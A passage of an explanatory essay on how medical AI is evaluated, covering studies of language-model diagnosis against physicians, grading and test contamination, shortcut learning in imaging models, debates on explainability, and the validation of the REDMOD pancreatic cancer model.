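Simulations give the AI and the physicians the same information, which is fair in one sense, but they remove things physicians normally use, such as how ill someone looks. Researchers also often select the patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that MAI-DxO's emergency set left out patients who went straight to intensive care and included only people with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. All of them had stayed in the hospital, as had all the patients in the o1 study, so neither study can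 show how often the AI would suspect a serious illness in someone who could safely go home.

### What the physicians had to work with

The physicians in the 2025 version of the MAI-DxO study could not look anything up online, but some of those in the 2026 version could use reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the physicians' accuracy on the journal cases as 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. The "4 times" in its headline therefore comes from the comparison with physicians who had no reference materials. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians who had them.

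That is still a very large lead, and easier access to information would probably not close it. The physicians with references had "textbooks and the internet", according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Neither that article nor IBTimes UK reports whether they could also use language models. The lack of other doctors to consult may matter more, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team.

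The physicians in the other three studies did not work as they normally do either. Those in Boston gave second opinions on patients they never met. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often care less about naming the disease than about deciding who needs care first, who should stay and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but told the Science Media Centre that, for this reason, the press release overstated the result by calling it a win in "emergency room decisions". The physicians compared with MIRA worked in the German emergency system but were diagnosing from American records. Those compared with AMIE treated people they could neither see nor examine.

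The number of physicians also matters. Two physicians in Boston and four specialists in the MIRA comparison are very small samples of their profession. At admission, o1 led the better Boston physician by two patients, while that physician led the other by seven.

### Who decides that an answer is right

Grading a free-text diagnosis requires deciding what the patient had and whether the answer is close enough to it. For MIRA and for MAI-DxO's emergency cases, the reference standard was the diagnosis in the hospital record. These diagnoses are independent of the people in the study, but they are sometimes wrong. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records behind MAI-DxO's emergency set and corrected 13 diagnoses, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82% on them. MAI-DxO scored 80.3%, which is close to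 that ceiling, so the score may be a poor measure of how much the system could still improve.

For the Boston patients, two physicians separately read each complete record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* shows that the same two physicians also graded the answers. They had far more information than those being tested, but the standard was still partly their opinion.

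AMIE's results depend even more on opinion, because a treatment plan has no single right answer. The study used British clinical guidelines as its benchmark, and one of AMIE's two components checks each case against guidelines. According to The Decoder, Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh, who was not involved in the research, said many of the reported advantages came from more precise and complete plans, not from clear differences in clinical correctness.

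#### Blinding the graders

Graders who know which answers came from an AI may score them higher or lower. Removing the names is not enough, because AI answers tend to have a recognizable style. The Boston researchers used software to reduce every answer to a plain list of at most five diagnoses, with abbreviations spelled out. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed.

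The graders also tried to guess who had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded. It mostly did, but some lists were evidently still recognizable. The first grader guessed on only about 16% of the lists and identified the source correctly for 15%, so nearly all of this grader's guesses were right.

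#### Agreement between graders

The two Boston graders gave exactly the same score to 54% of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) puts physicians' agreement on these emergency cases at 88%, because it counts any two scores within one point of each other as agreement. An answer needed at least a 4 to count as correct, so a 3 and a 4 count as agreement even though the graders disagreed about whether the answer was right. The Boston graders settled their differences by discussion, which produces a single score but doesn't show what another pair would have decided.

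Graders can also agree often just by chance. In another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians gave the same score to 87% of the model's plans for further tests, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26. If two graders each approved 90% of plans without reading them, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the plans. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 87% agreement would give (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28.

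#### Credit for long answers

A scoring guide can favor an AI even if the graders apply it perfectly. The most quoted result from the *Science* paper on o1 comes from five written cases about managing patients' care, not from emergency patients. An early version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 89% on these cases, and physicians had 34%. As allenlimd points out, the guide for one question awards 19 points across 22 items and subtracts nothing for unnecessary tests. An AI that lists everything can collect most of the points and outscore a physician who orders only the few tests that matter. The physicians' answers also came from an earlier study, as they did in most of the paper's other experiments.

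A model's measured diagnostic accuracy depends heavily on whether the right diagnosis has to come first. On 101 journal cases, o1-preview's accuracy was 66% when only its top diagnosis counted and 81% when any of its first ten did. Buckley and colleagues found a much larger gap when they gave GPT-5 only the first 40 words or so of journal cases that typically run to more than 1,000. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases, but ranked it first for 12%. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the scoring rewards good guesses about typical patients and does not test whether a model revises its diagnosis as new facts come in.

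The limit of five diagnoses makes this criticism less serious for the Boston emergency cases, but the criticism still applies because anyone who listed only two had fewer chances to be right than someone who listed five.

#### AI graders

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to grade answers. In the 2025 MAI-DxO study, OpenAI's o3 model graded answers from a system that also ran on o3. Physicians checked 112 of the grades, half of which were for other physicians' answers, and disagreed with five. In four of those five, they thought the AI grader had been too strict.

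That is a good result, but it may not carry over to other tasks. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models, then had several language models grade the same answers with the same scoring guides. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with one another. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them only 30% and 28% of the time. Gemini gave an average mark of 74%, compared with 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude. No model was consistently harsh. Claude was the strictest of the three on the journal cases but the most lenient on the Boston emergency cases.

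A strict grader does little harm to a comparison if it is equally strict with everyone, but a grader can distort the comparison by favoring one side, for example by preferring longer answers or answers from its own model family. Earlier research had found that language models recognize and favor their own text. Buckley and colleagues tested for this self-preference on four of their five tasks and found no systematic favoritism. They left the preference for length for others to study with their data. One test is to pad some answers with true but useless sentences and see whether their marks go up.

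Buckley and colleagues also trained a small model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, and its grades reproduced the main findings of five published studies, including the Boston one. This shows that PrecepTron learned to grade as those physicians did, so if they gave too much credit to long lists, it will too.

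### Cases the model may have seen

With most commercial language models, outsiders cannot check whether a test set is truly external, because the developers don't publish the training data.

The Boston emergency records are the most convincing of the four test sets because they were private, but they come from a single hospital. MIRA's cases and MAI-DxO's emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database drawn from the same hospital's records and available to researchers worldwide. MIRA's developers concede that their models may have trained on it, which would make the measured accuracy a best case. MAI-DxO's developers also set aside 163 records from the same collection to build the system, so the 325 test records are an internal test set. AMIE's patients were actors, so its test involved no outside hospital.

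A common way to check whether a model has memorized test cases is to compare its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview on 143 journal cases. The model included the right diagnosis in its answer for 87 of 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (73.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Carneiro reads this as a sign that memorization is unlikely, though still possible, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. With so few newer cases, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −10 to 23 percentage points, so the test could have missed a 20-point boost from memorization.

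Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest journal cases hidden while developing MAI-DxO, and it did about as well on them as on the rest. Most of the 56 were too recent to have been in the training data of the models they used. But a newer model may have been trained on those cases, so they no longer provide the same safeguard when it replaces the old one. To test GPT-5, Buckley and colleagues use only cases published from 2025 onward, while MAI-DxO's journal cases go back to 2017.

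Researchers can also alter the cases. Suppose a published case describes a feverish traveler whose blood test shows malaria. If researchers change the test results to indicate typhoid, a model that has memorized the case may still answer malaria. They can also change details that should not matter, such as the order of the symptoms, and check whether accuracy stays the same. A physician has to confirm that each altered case still makes medical sense, and the human participants should get the same versions.

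Unpublished cases avoid this problem. Brodeur and colleagues used six that earlier researchers had kept private for this purpose. The model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%. The model's estimated lead was 20 points, but with only six cases the interval ran from just below zero to 41. The paper's title no longer included the word "superhuman" when *Science* published it, but the abstract still claims that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. Its lead was not significant on these six cases or in a test of whether the model listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

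### Models superseded before publication

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the *Science* paper appeared in April 2026. By then, as the paper acknowledges, newer models had replaced o1. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash, all out of date by the time the *Nature* papers came out. MAI-DxO's GPT-5 is a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, which other researchers were already testing in 2026.

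The delay hardly matters for the general claim that language models can beat physicians at such tasks. If an old model did it, a current one probably can too, so the published scores are more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do. The delay matters more to a hospital, because the model it can buy is not the one in the paper. Newer models are usually better, but not at everything. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

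Claims about why a system works can go out of date even faster. AMIE's developers built an elaborate structure around their model, with one part to talk to the patient and another to consult guidelines. This helped Gemini 1.5 Flash a great deal, but most of the benefit disappeared with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, The Decoder reports. MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors also made little difference to accuracy in 2025. o3 alone got 78.6% of the journal cases right, compared with 81.9% with the panel, although the panel also cut the estimated cost of tests by 40%.

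Researchers could keep up with new models by saving the cases and the physicians' answers, then running each model on the same cases and scoring its answers with a grader such as PrecepTron. But cases lose their value once they are public, because future models may train on them. This now applies to the five patient-management cases, which Buckley and colleagues released so that others can repeat the test.

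## Checking whether the model relies on a shortcut

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A model trained on those X-rays can score well by finding the drain. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists this among the known shortcuts in medical imaging. Such a model would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A test set full of treated patients would not reveal the problem, even with a perfect reference standard and a fair comparison with radiologists.

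### Cases old and new

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early example. It used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites, so a pneumonia model could easily use the hospital to predict pneumonia. A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

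The same model scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which is no worse than its results within either of the hospitals it was trained on. It had lost only the advantage of telling those two hospitals apart. A further experiment is better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues kept the overall share of pneumonia in the training data constant, but made pneumonia about ten times as common in X-rays from one hospital as in those from the other. This improved the results on new X-rays from those hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

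Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of Covid-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on such data and found that they lost half of their performance on images from other hospitals. The letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left or right looked different in the two collections. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the model's estimate moved toward the collection that the marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Cropping out the markers would not solve the problem, because an image's overall contrast and sharpness can also act as shortcuts, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*.

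*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the hip fracture model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after matching. It also reports that a network could identify the scanner model from an X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00. *SHORTKIT-ML* misreports this as the scanner predicting fractures perfectly.

A newer case involves models that predict a tumor's mutations from microscope slides. Researchers tested such models on samples from more than 8,000 patients, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). Mutations in a gene called BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, another feature of some tumors, so a model can predict the mutation by recognizing the instability. Accuracy fell substantially when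 the researchers looked only at tumors with the instability, or only at high-grade breast cancers. Although this shortcut reflects real biology rather than a quirk of one hospital, it gives the wrong answer for patients who have one feature without the other, which could mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug that targets BRAF.

### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Side markers differ between hospitals, so an external test can expose a model that relies on them. But hospitals everywhere tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to get out of bed, so an external test may miss a model that relies on signs of a portable machine.

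Suppose that at every hospital, 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients have their X-ray taken on a portable machine. If we pair each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, a model that detects only the type of machine ranks the pneumonia patient higher in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs. It scores both patients equally in another 38%, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. It would have the same AUROC if tested at a hundred hospitals. But if one hospital began using portable machines for all its patients, the model would flag every patient there as having pneumonia.

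DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. A model could therefore use either one as a shortcut that still works in external tests. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of Covid-19, even though the models kept half of their performance on external data.

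### A baseline that ignores the image

The easiest check is to train a simple model on the patient's age, sex and hospital, along with anything else recorded before the scan. If this model does nearly as well as the image model, the image model's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects the disease.

In the hip fracture study, predictions based on facts about how the hospital handled the patient, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, had an AUROC of 0.89. Predictions based on the image alone had an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the image to those facts brought no improvement. In the cancer study, the AI models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions based only on the tumor's grade, which pathologists already assess.

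A baseline that performs well shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it, and one that performs poorly rules out only the recorded variables as shortcuts. Adding the model's score to the baseline and measuring the improvement over the baseline alone is more informative, because a hospital already has the baseline information.

If a model has partly inferred a patient's age from the image, a doctor who then adjusts its prediction for age counts age twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and patient facts together.

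### Matching on suspected confounders

A confounder is a variable linked to both the model's input and the answer. Matching selects cases and non-cases that are alike on the confounder, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues used matching to test whether AI could detect Covid-19 from the sound of a person's voice or cough (*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, 2024). By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that it could, and 44 of them reported performance above 0.90.

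The study had recordings from 67,842 people with a laboratory test result. Most people in the national testing program had sought a test because they felt ill, so symptoms were far more common among those with Covid-19 than among those without it. The left half of the table below applies the study's percentages to a group of 1,000 people, and the right half shows what remains after matching on symptoms.

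| | With Covid-19 | Without | With Covid-19, matched | Without, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 334 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| No symptoms | 13 | 478 | 13 | 13 |

Before matching, a rule that ignores the recording and flags everyone with symptoms flags 334 of 347 people with Covid-19 (96% sensitivity) and correctly leaves 478 of the 653 others unflagged (73% specificity). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.85.

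To match the groups, researchers keep equal numbers of people with and without Covid-19 in each row. Only 175 uninfected people have symptoms, so researchers keep 175 of the 334 infected people who do. They also keep 13 of the 478 uninfected people without symptoms, to match the 13 infected people without symptoms. The rule now flags 175 of 188 people in both groups, which gives it a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 7%, and an AUROC of 0.50.

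The AI model's AUROC was 0.846 before matching, almost the same as the symptom rule's. It fell to 0.619 on a test set of 907 people with Covid-19 and 907 without, matched on age, gender and symptoms. Retraining the model on matched data raised this only to 0.635, so learning the shortcut had not kept the model from finding a strong signal in the audio. In a test set built to resemble the general population, symptoms and demographic data gave an AUROC of 0.757, and adding the audio raised it to 0.787.

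Even the 0.619 may be too high, because researchers can match only on what they have measured. Coppock and colleagues attribute part of that score to other confounders. But matching can also remove genuine evidence. Covid-19 causes coughs, so a model that detects a cough is detecting an effect of the disease. The matched result measures what the recording adds to a list of symptoms. That is the right measure for a screening tool only because people can report their symptoms for free.

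A good model can perform just as well after matching. Badgeley and colleagues repeated their test on another team's hip fracture model, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they could match on fewer variables.

### Masking, removing and swapping the image

If a model needs the lungs to detect a lung disease, hiding them should greatly reduce its accuracy. Maguolo and Nanni, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2021), blacked out the center of chest X-rays, removing most of the lungs. Models trained on what remained could still identify which collection an image came from, which showed that the data contained a shortcut. To find out whether an existing model uses one, evaluators have to mask the test images without retraining the model.

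Covering part of an image with a black box may also cause errors simply because the model has never encountered one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared masking the region that radiologists had marked with masking an equal area elsewhere. A model may also have legitimate reasons for staying accurate when the diseased region is masked. For example, a pancreatic tumor can widen the duct beyond it, so a model could detect the cancer from the duct even with the tumor hidden.

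Models that take a written question along with an image need another check, because they may be able to infer the answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without receiving any images. Leading commercial models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six sets of questions when the researchers left out the images. Some of that is guessing, since a model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its accuracy by answering at random. The models did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so evaluators who tell a model the image is missing may underestimate how much it can infer from the text.

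Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with another patient's. They tested eight downloadable systems, though not the most capable ones available. One of them, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Four systems that used the image changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and 18% to 26% when it called for the same one. Another system, Mistral-Small-4, changed about 15% in both situations, so it reacted to the image but not to the finding in question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

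Swapping the whole image shows that a model uses something in it, but that could still be the scanner or a side marker. Lotfinia and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analyzing swaps between X-rays taken from the same direction. For these swaps, the gap between the two rates of change shrank from 23–42 percentage points to 16–34, so X-ray direction may have accounted for some of the gap.

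### Predicting the site from the model's features

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces a score. Evaluators can train a simple classifier to predict the hospital or scanner from those features. The classifier usually succeeds, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can encode the scanner without relying on it for the diagnosis (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

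*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site where a brain scan was taken can be recovered from a network's features before the network is trained. In the hip fracture study, a network trained only on everyday photographs grouped the X-rays mainly by scanner. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, because training can account only for information that is recoverable from the trained model but not from the untrained one.

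Evaluators can also delete the site information from the features and test whether the diagnosis is still accurate. But sites differ in their patients as well as their scanners, so if one hospital treats sicker people, deleting site information may also delete real signs of disease. Digitizing the same tissue on several scanners is a cleaner test, because the biology is constant and any change in the model's output must come from the scanning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a method that used such matched images to make a model's features more alike across scanners. The variation in the model's predictions between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121, and its AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768, so reducing the scanner's influence did not make this model less accurate.

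### Information from after the prediction

The chest drain and the arrows that doctors had drawn on some of the published Covid-19 X-rays are examples of leakage, in which a model uses information from after the time of prediction. For hospital records, evaluators can trace when each input became available, remove those that came after that time, refit the model and compare the results.

Serious leakage can raise the AUROC only slightly. Suppose a model gives a patient who later dies a higher risk than 90% of survivors, and leaked information raises that to 99%. The patient's contribution to the AUROC rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, but the share of survivors ranked above the patient falls from 10% to 1%. In the hospital death predictions that Bao and colleagues studied, leakage added only 0.07 to the AUROC but 0.38 to the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive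 predictive value averaged over levels of sensitivity.

Looking for suspicious column names is not enough. In simulated records, a filter based on names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns. A check based on where each column came from still caught it every time, but that check depends on honest and complete documentation.

### What a heat map adds

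All these checks require someone to suspect a particular shortcut. Heat maps are meant to show what the model used even when no one has a shortcut in mind. A common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colors the pixels with the largest effect.

Heat maps helped to expose the Covid-19 shortcuts by highlighting side markers and image edges. This made DeGrave and colleagues suspicious enough to run the swaps, which provided most of the evidence.

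Some heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones. A faithful map should then change completely, because the network can no longer recognize anything. Two of the methods tested, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same map, largely because they trace the edges in any image. Simple gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM passed. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) applied this and other tests to eight methods, including whether the map found the abnormality and whether retraining the model gave a similar map. Every method failed at least one test.

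Even a faithful map would be little help with a shortcut such as contrast or sharpness, which affects the whole image.

A model's written explanations are also unreliable evidence that it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models confidently described details of images they had not been given. Their small text-only model, which had no access to the X-rays, sometimes wrote justifications indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

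### Explanation or demonstrated reliability

Hunsaker and colleagues criticize PANORAMA for not reporting its detection maps. They cite research finding that such explanations are among the most important ways to win radiologists' trust, though it is disputed whether explanations should have that effect.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin opposes both unexplained models and explanations added afterward. Rudin argues that an added explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. People who make serious decisions need the real reasons for a model's output. Models simple enough to read are often just as accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, so hospitals should use readable models.

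A pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 supports this. Because they could read the model, they noticed that it treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. An unreadable model could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. The premise about accuracy is much weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to models that justify a diagnosis by showing similar patches from earlier images, but a person comparing two patches still has to guess which similarity mattered. If experts cannot see the signal at all, such patches may not help them understand the diagnosis.

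Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but conclude instead that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations do. They argue that current methods cannot reliably show why a model reached a decision about one patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted lung will tend to assume that the model found what a doctor would look for there, so an explanation can increase confidence in a wrong answer. However, validation on external data would have missed some of the shortcuts in the Covid-19 models, while heat maps gave the researchers their first clues. This limits the argument but does not refute it, because Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults. A heat map may therefore be useful in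 an audit but misleading to a doctor deciding about one patient.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends unexplained models by pointing out that medicine already uses treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible mechanism, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools. But few AI models have been tested as well as modern drugs, which gain acceptance through randomized trials that measure patients' health. Most evidence for AI is accuracy on old cases, where a model that relies on a shortcut can score well. A model's input also changes with every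 new scanner, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital. London would limit systems to the tasks they have been tested on, and the argument is persuasive for a model with evidence as strong as a drug trial's.

Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is usually right. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of this requires anyone to follow the model's internal steps, so a doctor can be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain. They add that this does not settle whether the doctor should act on it.

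The theory does not specify which cases count as the same process. The mammography program in the Swiss study did much worse on images from Philips machines, so a woman scanned on one had less reason to trust a negative result than she would have assumed from the program's overall sensitivity. A shortcut creates the same problem, because the model is reliable only while the shortcut and the disease occur together. Nobody can tell when that will stop without knowing what the shortcut is. Experts could normally help identify it, but they can help much less when they cannot see what the model is responding to.

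## Validating a model whose signal no expert can see

REDMOD, the model for detecting early pancreatic cancer, flags CT scans that radiologists had read as normal, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who re-examine these scans often still find nothing wrong, so asking them to confirm a flag or recognize what the model is responding to is a much weaker check.

### How REDMOD works and how it scored

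A team led by the Mayo Clinic developed REDMOD. One program automatically outlines the pancreas on the scan. Another calculates 968 numerical features that describe the brightness and texture of the tissue inside the outline, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. A feature might measure how often neighboring points in the image are equally bright. The developers kept the 40 features most closely related to the later diagnosis and with the least overlap with each other. Nine in ten of these came from images passed through wavelet filters, which separate coarse patterns from fine detail. An ensemble, meaning several models that pool their predictions, then turns the 40 numbers into a score.

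Hall (2026) reports in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that the study used 219 scans from people who developed pancreatic cancer 3 to 36 months later and 1,243 from controls who stayed free of it for at least three years. The training set contained 156 scans from the cancer group and 813 from controls, and the test set contained the remaining 63 and 430.

REDMOD's AUROC on the test set was 0.82. At its default threshold, it flagged 46 of the 63 cases later diagnosed as cancer and 81 of the 430 controls, according to ScienceAlert's *AI can spot pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, study finds*. Two radiologists also read the scans without AI. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their average specificity, which many other reports left out.

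| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| REDMOD | 73.0% | 81.1% |
| Two radiologists | 38.9% | 92.2% |

The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because the test included only 63 cancers. The Wilson method, which is more reliable than the simple formula with few cases, gives a 95% interval of 61% to 82%, close to the published 60.0% to 78.7%. The published interval for the AUROC, 0.81 to 0.83, is much too narrow for a test of this size. A standard formula that accounts for the number of patients gives about 0.75 to 0.89.

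The same team had reported higher scores for earlier models. *Radiomics-based Machine-learning Models Can Detect Pancreatic Cancer on Prediagnostic Computed Tomography Scans* (Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues, 2022) reported an AUROC of 0.98 on 45 people later diagnosed with the cancer and 83 controls. *Automated Artificial Intelligence Model Trained on a Large Data Set* (Korfiatis, Suman and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.91 on 100 people later diagnosed and 134 controls, using a different kind of model trained on visible tumors. The decline to 0.82 suggests that nobody should expect 0.98 at a new hospital, but it does not prove that the earlier figures were inflated, because the models and patients differ.

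### What a later diagnosis can settle

REDMOD's reference standard is whether the person later developed cancer, which a pathologist determines by examining tissue, so no expert has to see anything on the scan. If the researchers had used the original radiologists' readings instead, all 63 later cancers would have counted as normal, and REDMOD's 46 correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

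A later diagnosis does not show that the cancer was already there at the time of the scan. REDMOD might be detecting a tumor too small to see, or a pancreas in which cancer is more likely to start, for example because of inflammation. The developers favor the first explanation and describe their target as "stage 0" cancer. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told Live Science that pancreatic cancer begins developing 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so these scans could plausibly contain some trace of it.

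Both kinds of model could be useful, but doctors would act on them differently. A flag for an existing tumor might justify a biopsy soon, while a flag for high risk might justify only regular scans.

### Sensitivity at the radiologists' specificity

REDMOD found nearly twice as many cancers as the radiologists, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. A radiologist with a specificity of 92.2% would flag about 34 of the 430 controls, compared with REDMOD's 81. A fairer comparison would be to raise REDMOD's threshold until it also flagged about 34 controls, then count the cancers it still found.

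The published AUROC allows a rough estimate of REDMOD's sensitivity at 92.2% specificity. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in people who later develop cancer and in controls, an AUROC of 0.82 means that the centers of the curves are 1.29 standard deviations apart. A specificity of 92.2% requires a threshold 1.42 standard deviations above the center of the controls' curve, which is 0.13 above the center of the cancer curve. About 45% of the cancers would score above that threshold. Starting from REDMOD's sensitivity and specificity at its default threshold, instead of its AUROC, gives about 53%.

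REDMOD's lead over the radiologists would therefore shrink from 34 percentage points to between 6 and 14, or about four to nine of the 63 patients. A 6-point lead would be hard to distinguish from chance. On the same assumption, the radiologists' results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79, only slightly below REDMOD's.

Other studies suggest that the real gap could be larger. Two radiologists in the 2022 study had an average AUROC of only 0.66. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from other models on scans taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis and found a sensitivity of 73% at a specificity of 92%. A model that achieved this on REDMOD's test set would be far ahead of the radiologists. REDMOD's developers could check whether its real gap is larger without collecting new data, because they already have the model's score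 for every scan.

The radiologists could also see some of the signal, since they flagged 38.9% of the later cancers but only 7.8% of the controls. The study's term "visually occult" means only that no mass was visible, so the scans could still contain indirect signs. Hall notes that the two radiologists had three years of experience after their residency, and more experienced specialists might have recognized more of these signs.

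### External cohorts without any cancers

The developers also ran REDMOD on people without pancreatic cancer, 539 from several hospitals and 80 from a public US National Institutes of Health collection. REDMOD did not flag 81.3% of the first group and 87.5% of the second.

These results show that the threshold does not produce a very large number of false alarms elsewhere, which could easily have happened if a new scanner had raised everyone's score. They do not show that REDMOD can detect cancer there, because a program that flagged 19% of people at random would also have a specificity of 81%.

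Researchers can test a model's sensitivity at another site, even for cancers that appear later. *Opportunistic Screening for Pancreatic Cancer using Computed Tomography Imaging and Radiology Reports* describes a separate Mayo Clinic study that identified 2,530 patients with suitable CT scans from before their diagnosis. The researchers held out all the patients from the clinic's site in Jacksonville, Florida, as an external test cohort.

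### Predictive value outside the test set

In the test set, 46 of REDMOD's 127 flags were correct, for a positive predictive value of 36%. But 13% of the people in the test set went on to develop cancer, far more than in any group that doctors are likely to screen. The table shows what would happen among 10,000 people if 1% had a cancer that doctors would otherwise diagnose within three years, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

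| | Cancers flagged (of 100) | People without cancer flagged (of 9,900) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDMOD | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% |
| Radiologists | 39 | 772 | 4.8% |

REDMOD would find 34 more cancers than the radiologists and raise about 1,100 more false alarms, or 32 for each extra cancer. A person's risk would rise from 1% to nearly 4% with a flag and fall to about 0.3% without one.

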